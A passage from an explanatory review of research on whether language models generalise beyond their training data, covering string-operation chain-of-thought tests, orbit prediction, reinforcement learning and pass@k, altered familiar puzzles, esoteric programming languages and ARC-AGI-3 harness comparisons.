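On shift–shift, the network shifted the string correctly and then rotated it. In its training data, a rotation followed every initial shift, so the network could ignore the second instruction whenever the first was "shift", which would explain the error. The 0.01% it got right is a coincidence. Zhao and colleagues point out that ANAN becomes NANA under either operation, and 26 of the 456,976 possible strings (about 0.006%) have this property.

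Networks trained only on rotate–shift applied the operations in that order even when given shift–rotate. Their answers were still right because the order does not affect the result. Someone who checked only the final answers would have concluded that the networks generalised perfectly.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain of thought reproduces patterns from the training data and becomes "a brittle mirage" beyond them. The main weakness of their experiment is its lack of variety. Two operations make four combinations, and no network trained on more than three. When they added a third operation, reversing the string, they again trained each network on at most three combinations, and it got all the steps right less than 10% of the time. Lake and Baroni's networks did much better on new "jump" commands when trained on more of them. In the 2026 transformer experiments described earlier, accuracy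 fell only gradually.

The networks' accuracy on a missing combination rose quickly when about 0.015% of the fine-tuning examples showed it. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. But where a network had already trained on both operations, the quick improvement also suggests that it needed little more than evidence that the second instruction matters.

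To test whether networks generalise to other lengths, the researchers trained them only on four-letter strings. The networks got 0% right on strings of two, three, five or six letters, often because they still gave four-letter answers. For example, rotating and then shifting IGLLQ should give TYYDV, but one network answered TYYV. Networks trained on a single number of operations likewise failed on other numbers. Here too, nothing in the training data indicated that the length could vary. When the researchers packed strings together and cut them into segments, exposing the networks to different lengths, accuracy improved on lengths other than four.

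To test the effect of format, they inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the question, and accuracy fell steadily as more symbols were changed. This test is the hardest to interpret because deleting a letter also shortens the string, and deleting an operation changes the task.

To test whether larger models behave the same way, Zhao and colleagues trained networks of up to three billion parameters and fine-tuned two existing LLMs, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct. Both LLMs reached 100% on familiar combinations of operations but only 8.52% and 0.01% on a new one. They got almost nothing right when given one or three operations instead of two. Evidently, size alone does not help when the training is this narrow. But fine-tuning used roughly three million examples, counting repeats, and if all of them have two operations, a model may learn to always perform two. The test does not measure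 what the same LLMs could do if someone explained the operations in words.

Zhao and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error from the distance between the training and test distributions, but this bound, like that of Ben-David and colleagues, is uninformative for a new task.

### Predicting orbits without the law of force

A model can predict almost perfectly without learning the rule behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planetary orbits. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton explained them by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of positions, each from a different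 solar system. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five random samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law all five times, so the search worked.

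In a broader test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets of invented quantities that depend only on the masses, positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different solar systems and different answers for similar ones.

The comparison was not quite even, because the transformer had to infer the masses from the orbits, and a small planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem in two ways. They gave the network two true force values from each test system, so that only the distance varied within each system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements reveal the ratio of their masses. The resulting formula, m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

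A more basic objection is that predicting positions never required the force. The simulated planets did not attract one another, so a network that had learned about ellipses could predict their positions perfectly, and Newton's law offered no advantage until the task changed. A test with the board game Othello also suggests that networks learn what the next prediction requires. After training on 20 million games, several types of network gave a legal move as their top prediction at least 99% of the time. Networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the board from the moves often made errors, but the boards they produced still allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the real ones. A model that learns to continue code might likewise predict the next line without keeping track of the values in memory. Training on program traces, which record those values, is one possible remedy.

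The design of the network matters too. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in did recover the law of gravity from orbital data.

Newton's law appears many times in LLMs' training text, so the result does not transfer to them directly. Vafa and colleagues gave three advanced models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the orbits from five solar systems and about 2% of the force values, and asked them to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, but the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the models had to recognise the law from ten values per system before applying it. The test was small and the models are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

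### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Developers use reinforcement learning with checkable rewards in a later phase of training, mainly for mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and the training makes the correct ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They do not know all the data that the models in this dispute were trained on, but they can compare a model before and after reinforcement learning.

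The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it for one problem, researchers collect n answers, count the correct ones, c, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the probability that k randomly chosen answers are all wrong. With two correct answers out of ten, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The score on a whole test is the average over its problems.

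Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 but lower pass@k for large k. Suppose the base model (the model before this training) solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems. For example, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on olympiad-level mathematics and tested it on 821 other problems from the same collection:

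| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the AIME 2024 contest, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After reinforcement learning, it solved 19, all among those 23. On a group of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its base model had not. Yue and colleagues therefore write that the trained model's solvable problems are "nearly a subset" of the base model's. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions did clearly better than its base model at every number of attempts per problem. The difference makes sense because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model already produces, while a stronger model's solutions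 are new training data.

The paper's results don't fully support its claim that base models consistently do better at large k. In its comparison of six training algorithms, three produced models with a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the 821 problems. All six did so on MATH500, an easier test, by up to 1.2 points.

Pass@k also counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that were easy to guess and read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest ones that remained. The base model had answered seven of these correctly. One case was unclear, but in five of the other six, at least one correct answer came from sound reasoning. Programs are much harder to get right by luck, and the programming tests showed the same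 pattern.

In their own example of a correct solution, the base model reaches the right answer despite two addition errors. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when it subtracts one from the other. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which requires both the reasoning and the answer to be correct. By that measure, reinforcement learning helped at every k. The result depends on how reliably someone can judge the reasoning, which is harder than checking a number.

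The training algorithm explains part of the limit. GRPO, a common choice, gives each answer the weight (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards for all answers to the same problem. If one of eight answers is correct, it gets a weight of about +2.6 and each wrong answer about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A curriculum that starts with problems the model sometimes solves and moves on to harder ones might avoid this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

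The dispute was still open in 2026. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites work from that year by Morris and colleagues which suggests that reinforcement learning mostly activates or rearranges abilities the base model already has. Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters and leave open whether models given much more training would eventually surpass the base model. Their finding therefore mainly applies to the open models and training methods of early 2025.

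For long tasks, the difference between a new ability and a more reliable old one matters less. If a task takes ten steps and a base model gets each step right 10% of the time, it completes the task about once in ten billion attempts. If further training raises the rate to 90% per step, it succeeds about 35% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but it would not have completed the whole task in any realistic number of attempts.

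## Familiar problems with small changes

The training data of commercial models almost certainly include well-known puzzles and school problems. Researchers can therefore change the names, numbers, wording or rules of a familiar problem and compare a model's scores on the two versions.

The comparison is only fair if both versions are equally hard. In that case, a model that has learned the general method should do about equally well on both, and a lower score on the altered version suggests that the model partly recalled the familiar one. Equal scores are harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the method, the altered version may resemble something in its training data, or a shortcut may work on both. Scores also vary by chance, so on 100 questions a model with a true accuracy of 80% will usually score between 72% and 88%.

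### Alice and her brother

Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is M + 1, however many brothers she has.

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) tested dozens of models on four versions of this puzzle, with at least 30 attempts at each version. GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost never when she had four sisters and one brother. Averaged over the four versions, GPT-4o got 58.9% right, Claude 3 Opus 50.7% and GPT-4 48.0%. Most other models of the time scored well below 40%, and many never gave a right answer. Taking the most common of several answers would not have helped, because that answer was wrong on the versions with low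 scores.

The researchers also checked whether the models could do each part of the problem. For example, they kept the description of the family but asked how many girls there are in total, which is again M + 1. Models that failed the original puzzle did well on this question, and on questions about the number of Alice's siblings or her sister's brothers. They could evidently count Alice along with her sisters, so the difficulty was probably in answering from her brother's perspective.

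These controls don't explain why one set of numbers is harder than another. The four versions also differ in whether the brothers or the sisters come first, and four versions are too few to reveal a pattern. Nezhurina and colleagues call the lack of variety a key limitation.

The puzzle became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month later, solved all four versions almost every time, but did badly on a closely related puzzle that the researchers had not yet published. In one version of the related puzzle, Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has (seven, counting Bob). Nezhurina and colleagues suspect contamination. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on examples of the original puzzle. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to almost 100% on most versions of the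 original, but stayed poor on the related puzzle. Leaked examples could therefore have produced Claude's scores, but it is uncertain whether they did, and a month is a short time for a new puzzle to get into a model's training data.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, did better. The researchers tested them on a version of the problem that replaces the siblings with friends, all of whom know one another and nobody else. It asks how many female friends one of Alice's male friends has, and the answer is still M + 1. The table compares the results with scores on the much harder problems of AIME 2024 and MATH-500.

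| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 70.0% | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 0.3% |

The last model gets most olympiad-level problems right but almost never solves the puzzle about friends. A score that low on such an easy problem suggests it misread the question the same way each time. The other models' scores also varied a lot between versions of the puzzle.

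Two closed OpenAI models, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged more than 70% on this puzzle and two harder ones, and their scores varied much less. But o1-preview scored below 60% on one version of a puzzle about two overlapping circles of colleagues and above 80% on another version that differed in only one number. By January 2025, when o3-mini came out, the failure had become much smaller in the best closed models but persisted in open ones. These results don't show whether it has disappeared since. A perfect score on the original puzzle today would be weak evidence that it has, because the puzzle has been public for more than two years.

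### School problems with new numbers

GSM8K is a popular collection of school mathematics problems with 1,319 test questions. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of these into templates, in which a program can replace the names and numbers. They set conditions so that the answers still made sense (for example, the number of children has to be whole) and generated 50 new versions of each problem. They also wrote longer versions with two extra conditions, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. Here are the scores of five of the 25 models, in per cent:

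| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Of the 25 models, 21 scored somewhat higher on the original questions than they typically did on versions with new names and numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

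The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Mirzadeh and colleagues calculated that the drops were statistically significant for nearly all models, but their calculation treats the score on the 100 original questions as exact. Ivanova and colleagues (2025) objected that this score is also subject to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions. The new problems also have slightly more three-digit answers, although the two models they checked for arithmetic added three-digit numbers almost perfectly.

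Mirzadeh and colleagues also take the variation in scores between sets of new questions as a sign of fragile reasoning, but for Gemma2-9B it is no larger than random errors would produce. The model's best score on a set of 100 questions was more than 12 points above its worst, and its scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points. If a model simply had a 79% chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation would be √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100), or about 4.1 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart. Gemma2-9B does fail some versions of a problem after solving others, which a perfect reasoner would not do.

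The versions with extra conditions are harder, so they don't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. In one original problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. The longer version adds a rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the cost to $18. Smaller models did far worse on such problems, while o1-preview did about as well as on the originals.

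Adding an irrelevant clause had the largest effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices totalling $291, and the question includes the fact that prices were 10% cheaper last year. o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

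Mirzadeh and colleagues' explanation is that training problems normally contain only the information needed to solve them, so a model can learn the shortcut of turning every number into an operation. As a remedy, they showed each model eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause. Scores stayed about the same for most of the models they discuss, although some weaker models improved a lot.

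Some of the clauses are misleading for people too. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but the "if" makes it seem relevant. Without human scores on the same questions, it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from such wording. The kiwi and inflation problems are clearer, and models got those wrong too.

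By September 2024, changing the numbers made little or no difference to the strongest models' scores, but adding an irrelevant clause still lowered o1-preview's by about 15 points. o1-preview was the best model in this experiment, but it is now two years old, so the results don't show whether its successors still make this mistake.

### Familiar tasks under different rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks, each with a changed rule. Changing a rule alters the method of solution, whereas changing only the numbers does not. The tasks included adding in base 9, running programs in an invented version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and judging chess openings in which the knights and bishops had swapped places.

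Base 9 has no digit 9, so a column carries over when it reaches nine. In 27 + 14, the 7 and 4 make eleven, which is one nine and two left over. Writing 2 and carrying 1 gives 42. A model that adds in base 10 despite the instruction gives 41.

A model might get this wrong because it does not know what "base 9" means, so the researchers added a simpler question to check that it understood each rule. For base 9, for example, they asked for the number after a given one. A model that knows the rule will say that 20 comes after 18. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the tasks than it did under the normal rules. In arithmetic, some models' scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. In a drawing task, 99% of GPT-3.5's programs were valid code when it drew objects the right way up, but only 62% were valid when it had to draw them upside down.

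The most informative result is that the models tended to do better with altered rules that are more common. Bases 9 and 11 are closest to base 10, but all four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use often. When GPT-4 had to place chords on guitars with altered tunings, it did best with drop-D, a popular alternative. Greater difficulty alone would not obviously explain this pattern, which supports the idea that the models relied partly on familiarity.

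The models still did better than guessing on most tasks under the new rules, so they were not relying on recall alone. Models that were better at the usual version of a task were generally better at the altered one too. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap with base 10, but it remained substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16.

Wu and colleagues accept that they could not always keep the difficulty equal. Base 11 has an extra digit, and a musician asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then convert it. They expect people could adapt to the new rules given enough time, but they did not test this. Their results are good evidence about the models of early 2023, but those models are too old for the results to show a weakness in current ones.

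### Right answers that are unlikely as text

A model can also fail when the rule and the difficulty stay the same but the right answer is less likely to occur in ordinary writing. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using tasks with exactly one right answer, such as reversing the order of a list of words. On such tasks, how likely the answer is as a piece of text should make no difference.

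It made a large difference to GPT-4:

| Task | Easier condition | Accuracy | Harder condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | likely sentence as answer | 51% | unlikely words as answer | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | likely sentence as answer | 97% | unlikely words as answer | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | common variant | 42% | rare variant | 23% |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher | likely sentence as input | 21% | unlikely words as input | 11% |

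Shift ciphers move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 appears on the internet more than 100 times as often as a shift of 12, though neither is harder to undo. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence had a shift of 12, it incorrectly wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

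The mistaken sentence is fluent English, as one would expect from a system that learned to predict text. Suppose a coded word gives the model odds of 3 to 2 for the right word over a wrong one, but the wrong word is ten times as likely at that point in ordinary writing. Multiplying the two gives odds of 3 to 20, so the model will probably output the wrong word. When the right word is also the likely one, the same preference for likely words corrects mistakes.

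The effect extends to arithmetic. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. This comparison is less clean than the others because a model may have memorised the temperature conversion. People would also find it easier to decode a sensible sentence than a string of unrelated words, so some of the effect is not specific to language models. But a person decoding letter by letter would not produce a completely different sentence.

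The same group later tested o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). The model did much better than earlier ones, especially on rare variants of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the answer was a likely piece of text. Training for reasoning had reduced the problem without removing it. In practice, the cipher is no longer much of an obstacle, because a model with access to a computer can write a few lines of code to undo any shift.

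### Neighbouring programming questions

Coding problems are easier to vary many times, because a program can check every answer. *The "Question Neighbourhood" Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs* (Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson) presents Turbulence, a test built from 60 templates for short Python tasks. One template asks for a function that adds up the even numbers in a list from position p₁ to position p₂. Each choice of p₁ and p₂ gives a new question, and all the questions from one template form a neighbourhood. A model that can solve the task for positions 1 to 8 should also solve it for positions 100 to 200.

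An answer counts as correct if the code is well formed, passes a fixed set of tests, and gives the same results as a reference solution on randomly generated lists. The researchers wrote all the questions themselves so that the training data was unlikely to contain direct copies. They tested 22 models at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and collected 1,320,000 answers.

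They computed three scores, because a model may solve a question on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose a model answers three questions five times each, and gets the first right five times, the second three times and the third never. Its accuracy is 8 out of 15, or 53%. Its correctness potential, the share of questions it solved at least once, is 67%. Its consistent correctness, the share it solved every time, is 33%.

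GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a few others did well, but all 22 models had gaps. They solved some neighbourhoods completely, a significant portion only in part, and others not at all. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, made some models more consistent but did little to improve accuracy. Honarvar and colleagues attribute the gaps to missing training data or faulty reasoning.

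The argument depends on all questions in a neighbourhood being equally hard. That is plausible for most pairs of list positions, but some values can create special cases in which an otherwise sound solution fails. The best results came from 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could not run their code during the test. A programming assistant in 2026 would normally run a function and correct it before returning it, and Turbulence does not measure how many of the gaps would then remain.

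Bug repair allows a more direct test of recall. Defects4J is a public collection of several hundred real bugs from Java programs, together with the developers' fixes. For example, if a bug made a loop stop one item too early, the published fix would move the end of the loop. Researchers could then alter the code so that the loop ends in the right place but starts one item too late. A model that still moves the end of the loop has probably recalled the published fix, because the altered program does not need it. Researchers who changed Defects4J bugs in this general way found that many still received the original fix.

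Repeating the old fix for a changed bug is better evidence of recall than a lower score. A harder problem would cause more errors, but there is no reason it should cause that particular error unless the old fix is also the obvious guess. A high score on the original Defects4J bugs can therefore overstate how well a model would repair new ones.

### Larger versions of familiar puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from a group at Apple that included Mirzadeh, made familiar puzzles larger instead of changing their details. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The same short method works for any number of disks, but n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

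The researchers had reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 write out every move needed to solve puzzles. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, even when the prompt gave the method. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although their output limit allowed more. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned to reason in a general way.

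Nezhurina and colleagues object that this design changes the problem's difficulty and the length of the answer, so a failure may be unrelated to generalisation. Small error rates add up over many moves, as in the earlier example of a ten-step task. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would solve a ten-disk puzzle about 36% of the time.

Alex Lawsen made two more specific objections in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He pointed out that the longest answers could not fit within the models' output limits. At ten tokens per move, a solution for fifteen disks would need about 330,000 tokens, but the limit in the experiment was 64,000. He also noted that some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat without leaving certain combinations together, had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, yet the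 test marked models wrong for not solving these puzzles.

Both objections are correct, and the results for those puzzles should be ignored. But the objections don't explain all the failures. The models were failing at about ten disks, where the moves would take only about 10,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed a solvable river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, although it could complete the 31 moves for five disks. The Apple group suggested that river crossings of that size are rare on the web. That would fit the other evidence on familiarity, but the two puzzles also differ in other ways.

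Lawsen also asked models to write a program that prints the solution for fifteen disks, and they succeeded. This shows that listing thousands of moves is a poor test of whether a model knows the method. Their success is weak evidence of generalisation, however, because the Tower of Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise and was almost certainly in the training data.

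## Tasks designed to be new to the model

A model can solve an altered puzzle partly by recalling the original. To prevent this, researchers keep their problems secret, invent rules that appear nowhere else, or choose problems that nobody has solved. None of these methods makes a task entirely new. A secret problem may closely resemble a public one, developers can train a model on games like those in a test, and an unsolved problem may need only well-known techniques. New tasks also tend to be hard, so a low score is difficult to interpret without comparing it with people's scores or with the model's score on the same problems in a familiar form.

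### Ordinary problems in esoteric languages

The second comparison uses esoteric programming languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models the same 80 problems in ordinary languages and in five esoteric ones. The problems range from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The code-sharing site GitHub has 684,596 projects tagged as Python, but only 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, whose programs look like the script of a play.

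Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. It has no variables and no way to write a number, so the simplest program that prints the letter A adds 1 to a cell 65 times and then prints the cell. In Befunge-98, commands sit on a two-dimensional grid and execution can change direction. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning.

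The best models solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. The highest score in any esoteric language was 11.2%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, and all the problems it solved there were in the easiest quarter. Every prompt included the language's documentation, so the failures were not due to missing documentation, but the experiment could not measure how much the documentation helped. Adding three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

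Sharma and Chopra say the test is hard for LLMs because the languages are rare in training data and, more importantly, because their syntax is deliberately exotic. The experiment does not separate these two causes, but the scores do not follow rarity closely. Every model scored 0% in Whitespace, although it has more GitHub projects than Befunge-98 (125 against 86). The comparison also includes no human programmers, who would surely find Brainfuck much harder than Python too. A rare language with an ordinary design would be a better test of unfamiliarity.

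The models in this experiment either could not test their programs or had at most five rounds of feedback. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six models a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The models could edit files, run programs any number of times and submit up to three answers per problem to hidden tests. The researchers left out the fifth language, Unlambda, because it ran too slowly. The table shows GPT-5.4's results on the other four languages in both experiments.

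| Language | One answer, no tools | Up to five rounds of feedback | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest models mostly wrote Python programs that generated the code, a technique called metaprogramming, instead of writing the code directly. On one Brainfuck problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-character output passed every test. In a generator, values can have ordinary variable names, so the programmer doesn't have to remember which cell holds which value, as they would when editing raw Brainfuck.

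When the researchers banned such generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. GPT-5.4 had solved five with limited feedback, so free use of the other tools helped it a good deal, but most of its success depended on turning the unfamiliar task into a familiar one. It still had to learn how Brainfuck behaves, though only well enough to build a few reliable parts in Python. People have long written programs that generate Brainfuck, so the strategy may come from the training data. Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the languages were absent from that data.

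Tools did not help every model this much. Kimi K2.5, an open model, averaged 11.3% over the four languages, against 99.7% for GPT-5.4. Yet the two score almost the same (76.8% and 78.2%) on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in popular Python projects. The weaker models needed more than the idea of a generator. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems when given written advice to build one, but it solved 64 when given a small library of working Python parts that contained no solutions. The same library raised the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's score only from four to seven.

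### Games without instructions

Invented rules give a model even less to recall than a rare language does, at least when the test is new. The test questions for the ARC puzzles described earlier were secret, but their format was public. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains how a developer could exploit this. A model invents similar puzzles and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the training covers most of the kinds of puzzle that could appear in the secret test.

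The Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, believes that this sort of training affected the results, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt neither mentioned ARC nor explained which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still referred to the 3s as green and the 6s as magenta, which matches ARC's colour coding.

For the third edition, released in March 2026, the Foundation built 135 small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what each key does, which objects matter and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, where the player has to learn how to move, then how to deal with the guards, then how to predict where the patrols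 will go. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differ from one another. They treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and their rules overlap little with those of the 25 public ones.

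The score depends on how quickly a player learns. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a* actions, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for the level, up to a cap slightly above 100%. A model that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Reasoning does not count as an action. Later levels have more weight, so in a game with five levels, completing only the first in the baseline number of actions earns about 6.7% of the points.

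The Foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this figure follows from how it selected them. It tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each game, and considered a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level on their first attempt. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's records that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but a score well below 100% is plausible because the baseline for each level comes only from people who completed it.

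The best score on ARC-AGI-3 at release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had reported a best score of 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, when the baseline was the second-best of ten players. The Foundation's revised paper of April uses an easier baseline, a player near the middle of those who finished the level. Even so, a model could score 0.50% on the 55 games used for the official ranking by completing the first level of about four games at the baseline speed and nothing else.

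### One model in two harnesses

Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on those 55 games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. At the same effort, the gap is about as large or larger:

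| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what they carry over from one move to the next. The Standard harness keeps only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's private reasoning, and when the conversation gets too long, it condenses the earlier part instead of dropping it, which is called compaction.

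This difference had already caused a dispute in July, when Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, officially scored 7.8%. OpenAI examined its games and found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

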